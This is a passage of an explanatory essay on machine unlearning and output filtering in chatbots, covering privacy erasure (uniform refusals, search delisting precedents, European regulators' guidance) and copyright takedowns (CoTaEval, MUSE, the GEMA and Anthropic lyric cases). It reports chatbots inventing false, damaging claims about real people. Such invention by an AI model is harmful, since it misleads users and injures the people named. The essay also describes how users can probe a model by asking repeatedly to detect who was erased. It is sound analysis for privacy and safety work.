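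Suppose the model's top guess is right at 190 of 199 positions in a passage that contains someone's address, and at 60 of 199 in an average unseen passage. Loss ascent continues until the count for the address passage drops to 60 or less. Jang and colleagues found that the larger models lost little or no general ability in the process, and that one small model's score on a language test rose from 37.6% to 45.6%. They also found that forgetting passages in successive groups did less damage than forgetting them all at once.

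However, Jang and colleagues' conditions have an upper limit but no lower one. A model whose top guess is right at none of the 199 positions passes, although a model that had never seen the passage would be right at about 60. Someone who can inspect the model's probabilities could notice that it assigns this one ordinary address a strangely low probability. Jang and colleagues also chose not to use membership inference, since they wanted to measure the risk to particular passages rather than the general privacy risk. Their test therefore shows whether a stranger can get an address out of the model, but not whether the stranger can tell that somebody removed it. A model could pass by refusing, inventing another address or producing garbled text.

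### One refusal for everybody

The table suggests a simple remedy, refusing questions about other people just as often. A developer could have the chatbot answer every question about a private person's health with "I don't discuss private people's health," whether the question is about Ilves or one of her colleagues. A uniform refusal conceals the removal as well as perfectly imitated ignorance does, because in both cases the observer gets the same reply whether or not the person is erased.

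A uniform refusal is also honest even if the diagnosis is still in the parameters, whereas a claim of ignorance would not be. It is easier to achieve than imitated ignorance because the developer doesn't have to predict what a never-trained model would say about Ilves. The purpose rule is therefore too strict when it requires replies about personal data to look like ignorance. The reply only has to avoid distinguishing Ilves from anyone else.

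Using the same refusal sentence for everyone isn't enough to protect the person. If extra training makes the chatbot keep refusing to answer about Marta Ilves, but it answers about her colleagues when the user asks again, the user can find the difference by asking twice. The rule also has to cover requests for confirmation ("A leaked list says Marta Ilves has epilepsy. Is that right?") and questions about who has a condition, such as which teachers in her town have epilepsy. It should be in place before anyone asks for erasure. If the chatbot freely discussed people's health until March and stopped in April, users could guess that a complaint had prompted the change, although they couldn't tell whose.

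France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has recommended something similar. According to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, the CNIL wants companies to put robust filters on a model's outputs when retraining would be disproportionate, and it prefers general rules against generating personal data to simple blacklists. With a general rule about health, a company doesn't have to store and protect a blacklist of names, which would also be a list of people who asked for erasure.

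Uniform refusal blocks many useful answers when requests concern less sensitive details. *Search engine delisting* (2026), a factsheet from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, describes a person whom a company directory still lists as an employee ten years after he left. Another example is an adult who wants to hide an embarrassing forum post from when she was 14. To conceal such requests completely, a chatbot would have to refuse questions about every private person's job and old posts, so it couldn't tell a customer who runs the local bakery.

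A developer can accept partial concealment for these details. Using the figures in the table, the chatbot would have to refuse about 9.4% of questions about other people to keep the chance that a refusal concerns someone whose data was erased at 1%. That rate may be reasonable for questions about old forum posts but too high for questions about bakeries. For health, sexuality and religious belief, which European law treats as especially sensitive, the developer could refuse every time, because strangers seldom have a good reason to ask.

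Public figures complicate rules about refusal. A rule that protects only private people requires deciding who is private, and an observer could learn something when the chatbot classifies a well-known person unexpectedly. A rule that covers everybody's health avoids that decision, but the chatbot would then refuse to discuss an illness that a president had announced on television. The rule could instead allow the chatbot to discuss what the person has made public, though this is harder to apply consistently.

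### The notice under every name

Search engines faced the same problem ten years earlier. On 13 May 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people could ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name. The web page stays online, and the link can still appear in searches for other words. Search engines then had to decide whether to tell users that results were missing.

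Google first considered marking search results from which it had removed links, as it does when it removes links to pirated works. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Show A Right To Be Forgotten Removal Notice* reports that European regulators objected because the marks would make it clear that particular people had wanted information suppressed. Google instead put a blanket notice under the results of most searches that appear to be for a name: "Some results may have been removed under data protection law in Europe." Google's *How are you implementing the recent Court of Justice* explains that the notice also appears on pages where nothing has been removed.

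The regulators published their reasoning that November in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on the Implementation of the Court of Justice* (2014). The Working Party, the advisory body that preceded the EDPB, wrote that a notice visible only where a search engine had removed links would strongly undermine the purpose of the ruling. It would accept a notice only if users could never conclude from it that a specific person had asked for a removal. It added that notices triggered by certain kinds of search are hard to manage consistently, and advised search engines to put a permanent general statement on their pages.

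A permanent statement is safer than a notice that appears for most names, because software has to decide what counts as a name and will miss some. Justia's *Google and the Right to Be Forgotten* (2014) describes an attempt to work out by elimination who had asked Google to remove a story, by searching for the people in it. The notice appeared for one person's name but not for another's, and the writer treated this as a clue. It was a weak clue, because Google was showing the notice for most names whether or not it had removed anything. But a mostly uniform notice can still lead people to suspect someone, possibly the wrong person. A chatbot that refuses health questions about 90% of private people and answers about the rest would have the same defect.

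Innocent people can also resent Google's notice that results may have been removed. In *Google's Innuendo*, Baines (2015) complained that it appeared under his own name, though he could think of nothing that might have led to a removal. It also appeared under John Keats and Eleanor Roosevelt. A chatbot's refusal can raise the same suspicion, depending on its wording. "I can't discuss Marta Ilves's health" sounds as though there is something particular about her, even if the chatbot gives the same reply about everybody. "I don't discuss private people's health" states the general rule without mentioning her.

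A careful notice cannot help if the information leaks elsewhere. Fortune (2014) reported that a newspaper learned Google was suppressing links to one of its old articles, about a court order that shut down fraudulent websites. The newspaper ran a new story naming two people from the old one, and searches for their names then returned it. The Working Party advised search engines not to routinely tell website owners which pages they had delisted, and the EDPB's factsheet still says they generally need not do so. For a chatbot, the equivalent leak would be a published forget set or a release note that describes individual requests.

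Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot check whether a company removes too much. The Working Party therefore encouraged search engines to publish their criteria and detailed statistics. A model developer could likewise publish how many erasure requests it received, how many it granted and on what grounds, without identifying anybody.

The search cases also provide criteria for deciding who should get protection. In an example from the EDPB's factsheet, a search engine may refuse a high-ranking official's request to hide an article about a recent corruption scandal in his office. The Working Party asks whether access to the information would protect the public against improper conduct, but it usually treats a public figure's health or family as private. It is more inclined to support removal for old, minor offences than for recent, serious ones.

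These criteria depend on the kind of information as well as the person, so a developer could turn them into uniform rules. One rule might be that a chatbot never mentions a private person's minor offence from twenty years ago, whether or not that person has asked for erasure. The businessman who wanted to pass off his fraud conviction as a privacy matter would then gain nothing by asking, because his request wouldn't change how the rules treat convictions like his.

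The Working Party thought delisting did little harm to freedom of information because the original page remained available. A newspaper story also remains available when a chatbot refuses a question about it, and the chatbot can still summarise the story for a user who pastes it in. But the leaked clinic list has no lawful original that anyone should be able to find, so in Ilves's case the chatbot has no reason to leave another route open. This counts against applying the search rules to chatbots in full.

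### Names that stopped a chatbot

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write one of a handful of personal names. They compiled lists of the names and looked for what the people had in common. Journalists soon reported that some of those people had complained about false statements the chatbot had made. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged one of the names by mistake.

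A filter like this stops nearly every reply that contains a listed name and almost no others, so it reveals who is on the list more clearly than anything in the table. It also affects everyone who shares a listed name, and it draws attention to people who may have wanted less. The mistaken flag shows that a blocked name is not good evidence of a removal request, though some observers assumed that the person had made one.

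A company might use such a filter because of complaints about false biographies. In April 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, complained to the country's data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI answered that it could not correct the date, and could block it only by blocking everything else about him. In 2025 noyb filed a complaint in Norway on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as having murdered his own children. The invented story included correct details about his family and home town, which made it more believable.

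### Invented facts and the duty of accuracy

A developer who imitates the never-trained model risks producing more such stories, because a faithful copy will also make things up. At the 74% rate of TOFU's stand-in, a developer who erased 1,000 people's data would train its chatbot to make 740 invented claims about real people's health in order to hide that it removed the true ones. Real chatbots probably invent answers less often.

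European data protection law requires companies to keep personal data accurate, and a false diagnosis is still a statement about Ilves. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) lists both rectification and erasure among the rights of people whose data is used to develop AI systems. The EDPB warns that a deployed model's handling of private information can damage people's reputations or lead to discrimination at work. An employer who reads that Ilves has diabetes could treat her just as badly as one who reads that she has epilepsy.

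It is also hard for her to get a false claim corrected. The Working Party says authorities are more likely to support removing a search result that gives a factually wrong and misleading impression of someone, but that the person must supply the information needed to show it is evidently wrong. For Ilves, that could mean revealing her epilepsy. Some laws, such as Virginia's, give people a right to have their data corrected, and Bogen and colleagues suggest that for a model this could mean retraining on the corrected data. That remedy suits an error in the training data, but if the model made the claim up, there may be no wrong document to correct.

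Deliberate substitution is acceptable when preparing training data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) suggests that developers replace real names and email addresses in training data with fake ones, especially when the content itself doesn't matter for training. If the clinic list says that an invented "Anna Berg" has epilepsy, the model may learn something about how clinics write lists but nothing about Ilves. An invented name can belong to a real person, so the developer has to choose it with care. A substitute answer, by contrast, keeps the real name and changes the illness.

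The never-trained standard avoids false claims about Ilves if the developer has taught the model to admit ignorance about all unfamiliar people. But then the model avoids those claims mainly because of that uniform policy, rather than the standard.

### Illnesses a model can infer

Even a perfectly retrained model may reveal Ilves's epilepsy through the kind of inference from similar people that Bogen and colleagues describe. A user might write that Marta Ilves is 34, recently stopped driving, wears a medical bracelet and takes a drug that doctors mainly prescribe for seizures. A model never trained on her name would probably suggest epilepsy. That answer meets the never-trained standard, so a developer who follows the standard has no reason to prevent it. For Ilves, the result is much the same as if the model had repeated the clinic list.

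Bogen and colleagues distinguish between deletion and suppression. If a company's system has stored the inference as a new record about a person, the company may have to delete that record. If the model is merely able to draw the inference, there is no record to delete, and suppressing the output may be more appropriate. They note that Californian regulators treat inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of a consumer, so the law may protect Ilves against a correct guess as well as a leak.

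A rule against discussing private people's health would cover this case if it also barred speculation about it, because refusing to speculate about Ilves alone would again single her out. The rule needs exceptions for users who describe their own symptoms and for nurses who describe a patient without naming him. But anyone curious about Ilves can also leave out her name and then apply the answer to her. The chatbot cannot prevent this without becoming useless for medical questions, because the user already has the facts that identify her.

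### When the training itself was wrong

Apart from what other people can learn about her, Ilves may object that nobody asked her before training a model on a stolen list. No reply can address this, since a chatbot that never mentions her would still contain whatever it learned from her record.

Under the EDPB's opinion, which answered questions from the Irish regulator, a trained model counts as anonymous, and therefore falls outside data protection law, only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, and that someone could obtain such data through queries, deliberately or not. Regulators must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Even an inconspicuous refusal doesn't meet this standard if a clever prompt or further training can bring the diagnosis back. The CNIL takes the same position, and Hunton's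 *CNIL Publishes Recommendations on AI and GDPR*, a law firm's summary, explains that people can exercise their rights over a model as well as its training data unless the model is anonymous.

The opinion still gives output controls a role. A company can sometimes process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh. The EDPB lists measures that may help a company pass this test, including output filters and later training that tries to remove or suppress personal data. It also suggests that companies let people report cases where a model repeats their data, with steps to reproduce them, so that the company can test unlearning methods on a real failure. But it warns companies not to confuse these extra safeguards with what the law already requires. A filter might help justify training on public web pages that mention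 Ilves, but it doesn't replace erasing the leaked list.

If a regulator finds the training unlawful, it can act on the data or the model directly. Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024), a law firm's summary of the opinion, lists remedies ranging from a fine or a temporary limit on processing, through erasing part of the dataset or certain people's data, to erasing the whole dataset or the model. The regulator has to consider proportionality, including whether the company could retrain. None of these remedies concerns how the chatbot should word its replies. Velli (2024) notes that erasure may be technically complex for models that learn from data, so it may be easier for a regulator to order than for a company to carry out.

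Removal can also affect whether the company may go on using the model. According to the EDPB, if a company trains a model unlawfully on personal data but then makes it truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not make its later operation unlawful, as long as running the model no longer involves personal data. A company that has only trained its chatbot to refuse can't rely on this, because the personal data is still in the model.

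Ilves could reasonably ask for both remedies, and they need not happen at the same time. According to PPC Land, the CNIL accepts periodic retraining, in which a company handles many requests in one run, and expects the company to give its users the updated versions. Until the model is retrained, a rule against discussing any private person's health can protect her without drawing attention to her. The company should keep the rule after retraining, since the new model could still guess her illness or invent one.

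Retraining also has no effect on the databases and websites that many chatbots search before they reply. For this reason, *CNIL's Recommendations on AI and the GDPR* separates the model from the system around it. If the system finds the leaked list on a website and the chatbot repeats it, the disclosure doesn't come from the model's training. Ilves would then have to send her request to whoever added that source to the system.

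## Copyright: blocking copies while keeping facts

The novelist complained that the chatbot recited her book. Under the purpose rule, the developer only has to stop the model from reproducing her text. The model may still name the book and its author and describe the plot, because the book is on sale and readers may lawfully talk about it. Refusing to discuss novels at all would make the chatbot much less useful without helping the novelist, whereas never discussing a private person's health protects Marta Ilves with little loss to users.

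A model that is blocked from copying a work can still state the facts in it, because nobody owns facts. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the United States Supreme Court held that a telephone company had no copyright in the names and numbers in its directory. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) applies that principle to chatbots, and uses "copyright takedown" for anything a developer does after training to keep a model from producing text too similar to a particular work. The word "takedown" comes from the notices that make websites remove infringing copies under American law, but when the paper was written, a takedown for models had no legal definition and most countries didn't require one.

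### Four requests about one novel

Suppose the novelist's book is called *The Tide Clerk*. Its main character, Joren Aske, keeps a harbour's records and discovers that his sister Lene forges them. A user sends the chatbot four requests.

| Request | Replies a takedown permits | Replies a takedown blocks |
|---|---|---|
| "Continue this passage," with the opening lines of chapter 3 | "I can't reproduce the book, but I can tell you what happens next." | The book's next lines, or a close imitation of them |
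| "Summarise chapter 3." | "Joren compares two ledgers and recognises his sister's handwriting." | A retelling so detailed that it replaces the chapter |
| "Who is the main character?" | "Joren Aske, a harbour clerk." | None |
| "Is there a novel called *The Tide Clerk*?" | "Yes," with the author's name | None |

Declining the request for a continuation and offering a summary is safer than having the chatbot write a paragraph of its own. Bogen and colleagues note that the law also gives authors the exclusive right to prepare derivative works, which are new works built on theirs. A new scene in which Joren confronts Lene might therefore infringe, though a parody would have a better defence.

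The answers about the plot carry some risk too. *Feist* concerned real telephone numbers, whereas the novelist invented Joren's job and Lene's forgeries. In 1998 an American appeals court ruled that a quiz book with 643 questions about the television comedy *Seinfeld* infringed copyright, because the show's writers had invented the "facts" it tested. Naming a main character is very unlikely to cause legal trouble, but a chatbot that answers hundreds of detailed questions about one novel is closer to the quiz book than to a review. The principle that copyright doesn't protect facts therefore applies better to newspaper articles than to fiction.

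### Exclamation marks in place of Tolkien

Copying is easy to stop if the developer doesn't care what else the model loses. In *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Arora, Gundavarapu and colleagues (2024) trained two small open models that knew little about *The Lord of the Rings* on the books. They then applied loss ascent with two added terms, one that rewarded irrelevant replies and one that protected ordinary replies. Given a line about hobbits who were surprised to see their friend, a trained model wrote dialogue for Legolas. After unlearning, it repeated the line and printed a row of exclamation marks.

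Similarity to Tolkien's text was measured with BLEU, a score based on shared word sequences. The smaller model's score rose from 0.13 to 0.67 after training on the books and fell to 0.01 after unlearning. The larger model's score rose from 0.27 to 0.71, then fell to 0.00. Both models' output ended up less similar to Tolkien's text than it was before they trained on the books, so the scores reflect avoidance of his language rather than a return to the models' earlier state.

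Unlearning repaired some of the damage from the training. One model trained on Tolkien had answered a question about the American president with "'George W. Bush,' said Merry", and after unlearning it left out Merry. But on ordinary prompts, the smaller model's similarity to the original answers rose only from 0.10 to 0.37, compared with 0.61 before any of this training.

The ByteDance researchers accepted unreadable output, such as a row of exclamation marks, for copyrighted text. Arora and colleagues did not report asking the models questions such as "Who is Frodo?", so their results don't show whether the models still knew the story.

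### How CoTaEval scores a takedown

Wei and colleagues built the CoTaEval benchmark to measure how much copying a takedown prevents and how much uncopyrightable knowledge the model keeps. They used CNN articles paired with questions about their facts, and book chapters paired with summaries. To test for copying, they gave the model the opening of a text and compared its continuation with the real one.

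A chatbot can copy a text because it memorised it in training or because it retrieved it from a website or database. Unlearning can help only with memorised text. Wei and colleagues simulated memorisation by training a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on the news articles, and retrieval by putting the protected text in the prompts of the original model and a larger one.

They measured similarity in eight ways. Two detect exact matches by finding the longest sequence that both texts share, one in characters and the other in words. Five detect near duplicates, for example by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. The last compares meaning, using a separate model that converts each text into a list of numbers.

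The win rate combines these measures into the probability that a method beats another one, picked at random, on a random text and measure. Because it only ranks methods against each other, a method with a win rate of 66% may still let the model reproduce long passages.

To find out what knowledge survived, they asked the model factual questions about the blocked articles and similar unblocked ones, then scored its replies by word overlap with the correct answers. They scored summaries of book chapters in a similar way. They also ran general tests of knowledge and conversation and timed the model's replies.

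The simplest of the eight methods is an instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer puts before every conversation. Microsoft's Bing Chat, for example, had an instruction not to violate copyrights in books, news articles or song lyrics. Another method adds random noise to the scores of the most likely next tokens.

Before the model adds each token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a sequence of words on the blocklist. If it would, the model takes its next choice, and MemFree checks again.

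Reversed context-aware decoding (R-CAD) searches a store of blocked texts for a passage that resembles the prompt, then scores each possible next token with and without that passage in view:

new score = (1 + α) · (score without the passage) − α · (score with the passage)

The method penalises words that become more likely when the model is given the original passage, and the constant α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the article's next word is "Wednesday", which scores 6 without the passage and 9 with it, while "today" scores 5 without it and 4 with it. With α = 1, the adjusted scores are 3 for "Wednesday" and 6 for "today", so the model writes "today".

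The other four methods are forms of unlearning: plain loss ascent, loss ascent with a retain term, loss ascent that keeps the model's probabilities on retained text close to the original ones, and preference training.

### What the takedowns cost

These are the results for memorised news articles:

| Method | Win rate against copying (%) | Answers about blocked articles | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
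| No takedown | 19.6 | 40.5 | 35.3 |
| System prompt | 54.1 | 33.4 | 34.0 |
| Random noise | 28.9 | 3.3 | 14.7 |
| MemFree | 24.8 | 36.2 | 35.3 |
| R-CAD | 41.7 | 40.5 | 35.3 |
| Loss ascent | 30.3 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
| Loss ascent with retain term | 64.1 | 16.9 | 15.8 |
| Unlearning with matched probabilities | 61.4 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| Preference training | 66.2 | 28.3 | 33.1 |

The three unlearning methods that best prevented copying also erased facts that copyright does not protect. Preference training lowered the model's score on the blocked articles by 30%. Loss ascent with a retain term lowered it by 58% and reduced the general knowledge score to below the 25% expected from guessing. The damage spread well beyond the blocked articles. After preference training, the model scored 24.7 on articles that were not blocked, lower than its 28.3 on the blocked ones.

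R-CAD appears to keep every fact, but only because it seldom intervened on the factual questions. It intervenes when the prompt closely resembles a blocked passage, and a short factual question usually doesn't. When Wei and colleagues assumed that it retrieved the right article every time, the score on questions about the blocked articles fell from 40.5 to 5.7. R-CAD also roughly halved the model's speed.

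MemFree kept most of the facts but barely reduced copying by these measures. It checks for exact matches, so copies with small misspellings and extra spaces got through. The system prompt was a reasonable compromise, though Wei and colleagues chose the best of six wordings and it still failed on some texts.

The smaller model handled retrieved text more easily. The system prompt raised its win rate from 25.4% to 59.1% and hardly changed its score on the blocked articles (53.9 before, 54.3 after). The prompt helped the larger, 70-billion-parameter model less, raising its win rate from 15.9% to 28.4%. MemFree raised the larger model's win rate to 62.8% and lowered its score on the blocked articles from 59.5 to 51.4.

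We can learn little about *The Tide Clerk* from these figures. Wei and colleagues left books out of the memorisation test because the model needed the chapter in its prompt to summarise it, so they couldn't tell whether copied text came from memory or from the prompt. Their score for summaries of retrieved chapters is also too crude to detect a loss of knowledge. Random noise cut the smaller model's news score from 53.9 to 19.1, but its summary score fell only from 15.3 to 13.3. Llama 2 is also an old model, released in 2023, and newer models may be much better at following an instruction not to copy.

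### One model, opposite marks

Several of the same researchers worked on *MUSE*, which treats surviving knowledge as a failure. Its forget sets are BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. A model succeeds if it copies no more of this text, and answers questions about it no better, than a model trained without the forget set. The copying and question-answering scores both measure word overlap, on a scale from 0 to 100.

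Two of the tested models show how far this departs from a copyright takedown. One is a news model after negative preference optimization with a retain term. The other used a method called Who's Harry Potter, which trains a copy of the model on the books until it has memorised them, and then moves the original model's predictions away from the copy's:

p_new = p_original − α · (p_copy − p_original)

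If the book's next word has a probability of 0.5 in the original and 0.9 in the copy, then with α = 1 its new probability is 0.1.

| Model | Measure | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Never-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Copying | 58.4 | 1.2 | 20.8 |
| News | Knowledge of the forget set | 63.9 | 54.6 | 33.1 |
| News | Knowledge to keep | 55.2 | 40.5 | 55.0 |
| Harry Potter | Copying | 99.8 | 18.0 | 14.3 |
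| Harry Potter | Knowledge of the forget set | 59.4 | 55.7 | 28.9 |
| Harry Potter | Knowledge to keep | 66.9 | 63.6 | 74.5 |

The news model passes the copying test but fails the knowledge test, because it still answers many questions about the articles it was meant to forget. For a copyright takedown, those answers are a good result. The model's real fault is that its score on the articles it was meant to keep fell from 55.2 to 40.5.

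The Harry Potter model comes closer to what copyright requires than any other model in the *MUSE* comparison. It lost four-fifths of its copying score and kept 94% of its score on questions about the books. It still fails the paper's tests for both copying and knowledge, because it copies slightly more than the never-trained model and scores far higher on those questions. Its average copying score of 18 could also include a few long recited passages, so a developer would have to check the worst cases. The method worked much less well on news, where the score for knowledge of the forgotten articles fell from 63.9 to 21.2 and the score for knowledge to keep fell from 55.2 to 28.3.

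The questions in *MUSE* don't always separate facts from expression. One asks what Aunt Petunia tells her son, and the right answer is a line of dialogue from the book, "There's more in the frying pan." Few lawyers would worry about a six-word quotation, but a long list of such questions could recover much of the dialogue.

A developer who accepts takedown requests will receive many. When the researchers enlarged the news forget set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, the unlearned models lost more of the knowledge they were supposed to keep. They also lost more with each of four successive unlearning requests. Adding another book to a filter's blocklist doesn't change the model, which is a practical reason to use a filter even if unlearning improves.

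### Preparing for takedowns before training

Developers can also make copying less likely during training. Wei and colleagues mention goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens of each text out of the training loss, so the model has less chance to learn a passage word for word. It had shown promise in reducing exact matches and word overlap, but nobody had yet tested it on Wei and colleagues' other measures.

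Another proposal is to train the model only on text whose licences allow it and keep protected works in a separate database that the model searches when it answers. The developer could then take down *The Tide Clerk* by deleting its record, but until somebody asks for that, the model could still copy the novel from the database. The developer would also have to be sure that the licensed text contains no stray copies of protected works, which is nearly impossible. A company might license Reddit posts without knowing which users had pasted chapters of novels into them.

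More recent methods intervene while the model generates text, for instance by restricting which tokens it can choose. *Position* classes these as external filters because they don't change the model's parameters. Leaving the parameters unchanged is acceptable if copyright only concerns the text that reaches the reader.

### Copying without the same words

Wei and colleagues illustrate close imitation with a paragraph about the Dursleys, Harry Potter's relatives. They count a version that changes most of the words but keeps every statement in order as an undesirable copy, and a two-sentence summary as knowledge the model should keep. Both versions state that Lily and James are Harry's parents and live far from the Dursleys, but they differ in how much of the original's detail and order they keep.

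A measure of similarity in meaning can't easily separate paraphrases from summaries, because a good summary of a chapter is supposed to have the same meaning as the chapter. A filter strict enough to catch loose paraphrases will also block many summaries, but with a more lenient filter, a reader could get a whole novel one reworded paragraph at a time.

American courts have no formula for substantial similarity that a programmer could implement. Bogen and colleagues describe the usual tests as subjective, and note that copying a feature such as a colour scheme may be a problem with one work but not another. Legality also depends on how the copy is used. A close imitation is more likely to be lawful as parody or criticism, and a user who makes a picture of Mickey Mouse and keeps it private is unlikely to face liability. The model usually has no information about what the user will do with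 its output.

### Mickey Mouse without Disney's pictures

Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse them. Some of these were personal photographs, such as holiday pictures from Disney World, in which Mickey Mouse appears. When prompted with "Mickey Mouse", CommonCanvas produced a figure that a court could find substantially similar to Disney's.

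The developers could delete those photographs too, but the model might still assemble something similar from other cartoon mice. Blocking outputs that resemble one drawing of Mickey might not block outputs that resemble another. The novelist has a similar problem, because a model retrained without *The Tide Clerk* may still learn from reviews and quotations of it.

The Mickey Mouse case also weakens an argument that a company might make in court. If a model retrained without the novel still produced a similar passage, the company could claim independent creation, which is a defence. Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning tempting but incorrect. The retrained model may have learned from the novel indirectly, through other copies or derivative works left in the training data. A different passage would also prove little, because training involves chance. The retrained model's output is therefore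 weak evidence in a copyright dispute, even if a developer can afford to retrain.

### A filter needs the text it blocks

A copyright filter, like any other, has to store some of what it blocks. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, has a filter that compares each suggestion and the code around it (about 150 characters) with public code on GitHub. If the filter finds a match or near match, it hides the suggestion.

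Storage is less of a problem for a published novel than for Ilves's diagnosis. The novelist already sells her text, and she or her publisher could supply it for the blocklist, which is how Wei and colleagues imagine takedowns working. MemFree also requires the developer to store less than R-CAD does, because it needs only a compact index for checking whether a word sequence is on the list, while R-CAD needs readable passages to retrieve. An author who distrusts the developer might reasonably agree to an index but refuse to hand over a manuscript.

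### German courts and the copy inside the model

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled in a case that GEMA, the collecting society for German songwriters and music publishers, brought against OpenAI over lyrics by nine authors. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, the court found that memorised lyrics were reproductions both in the model and in its replies to users. Under that ruling, even a filter that blocked every copy in the replies would leave an infringing copy in the model.

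European copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text. The court held that this exception covers temporary analysis but not lasting copies in a model, according to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the infringing replies, although users had typed the prompts.

GEMA proved memorisation with simple requests, such as asking for the chorus of the song "Atemlos". IRIS Merlin, a legal newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory, reports that comparing the replies with the originals was enough to convince the court. So a developer that filters out memorised lyrics also hides the easiest evidence against it, while the copy remains in the parameters.

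The Munich court's ruling still wouldn't oblige a developer to make the model forget facts about the songs. The court's reasoning depended on text that users could extract from the model, so a developer could try to remove the memorised wording and keep the songs' titles, writers and subjects. The method that came closest to doing this in *MUSE* changes the output probabilities while the model writes and leaves the parameters unchanged, so it might not satisfy the court.

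The ruling is also relevant to substitute answers. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary, *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the court dismissed a claim that altered lyrics with incorrect attributions violated personality rights. If a chatbot invented a passage and attributed it to the novelist, she might therefore struggle to win a personality rights claim in Munich, even though her readers would be misled.

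Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright* reports that OpenAI has appealed. On 31 July 2026 the same court went further against Suno, a service that generates music. GEMA had entered the original lyrics, title and style of well-known songs, without describing the melodies, and Suno's models produced recognisable versions of them. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) lists four infringements: copying the songs for training in the United States, memorising them in the model, offering the model to the public, and producing the outputs. The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which is still a copy although it loses some of the original.

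Suno disagrees with the ruling and may appeal. Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* contrasts the decision with *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, in which the High Court in London took a different approach to what counts as a copy. Until higher courts decide, a developer in Germany can't assume that blocking outputs is enough.

### Guardrails and the quarrel over training

American judges have mostly asked whether training is fair use, a defence that allows some unlicensed copying, especially for a new purpose. In 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training on legally obtained books was fair use, but Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated copies (The Conference Board, *Judge Preliminarily Approves Settlement in Anthropic Copyright Case*, 2025). Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case but warned that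 training would often not be fair use.

The Munich court considered both American cases when it rejected Suno's fair use defence. It distinguished them from Suno's because the outputs in those cases had given users little or none of the training data, according to The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights*. On that reasoning, a takedown that works helps a developer defend the training as well as the model's replies.

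The music publishers' case against Anthropic is a clear test of whether rights holders will accept a block on copying alone. Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued in 2023 over the lyrics of about 500 songs. They asked the judge to order effective guardrails on Claude's output and to forbid Anthropic from training on their lyrics. *What Anthropic's deal with music publishers does and doesn't do* explains that a January 2025 agreement covered only the request for guardrails.

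Under the agreement, Anthropic keeps its existing guardrails and applies them to future models, and the court settles disputes about how they work, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic reaches agreement with music publishers over AI copyright dispute*. Neither side admitted fault. Straight Arrow News' *Music publishers, AI company Anthropic reach deal over copyrighted song lyrics* describes the guardrails as preventing Claude from reciting protected lyrics and from writing new ones based on them. Similarly, in the safer response to the request to continue *The Tide Clerk*, the chatbot declines to write its own next scene.

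The lawsuit continued despite the guardrails. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused to stop Anthropic from training on the lyrics. In October 2025 she let claims over copying by Claude's users go ahead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Must Face Claims Over Users' Song-Lyric Infringement* (2025). A year after the agreement, the publishers asked her to rule that the training and the outputs infringed 499 songs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026).

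Part of the music publishers' complaint against Anthropic concerns lyrics that copy nothing. At a hearing on 21 October 2026, their lawyer said that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for "synthetic" lyrics in six months and could flood the market that human songwriters depend on. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the publishers couldn't identify any specific harm, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on 'fair use' defence* reports. No takedown could address this complaint, because a takedown still permits an original song about heartbreak. If the publishers win on this point, the remedy will be a licence, damages or a limit on training.

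Judge Lee appeared open to the idea that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Atkins, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*, 2026). Nine days later she complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute (Atkins, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*, 2026). The categories matter because the law may treat a recited chorus, a mixture of several songs and a wholly new lyric differently. On 4 November a federal judge in California dismissed publishers' claims against Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs but let them amend the complaint (Atkins, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*, 2026).

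Some rights holders have accepted payment. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany*, Warner Music settled with Suno in November 2025 and licensed its music to the company, and Universal and Warner have settled with Suno's rival Udio. GEMA also wants developers to license its songs and pay the writers. These organisations would use unlearning at most as a fallback when developers won't pay.

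### Announcing the removal

Search engines are much more open about removing links for copyright than for privacy. Google marks the results page when it removes a link to a pirated work. It also sends copies of complaints to Lumen, a public database where readers can often see who complained and about what. However, the published complaints can direct readers to the pirated copies.

A chatbot can announce a copyright takedown without exposing anyone if it names only the work and the work is already public. It could say, "The publisher has asked us not to reproduce this book, but I can summarise it," so that the user knows why the text is missing and what the chatbot can still do. It could also say where to buy the book.

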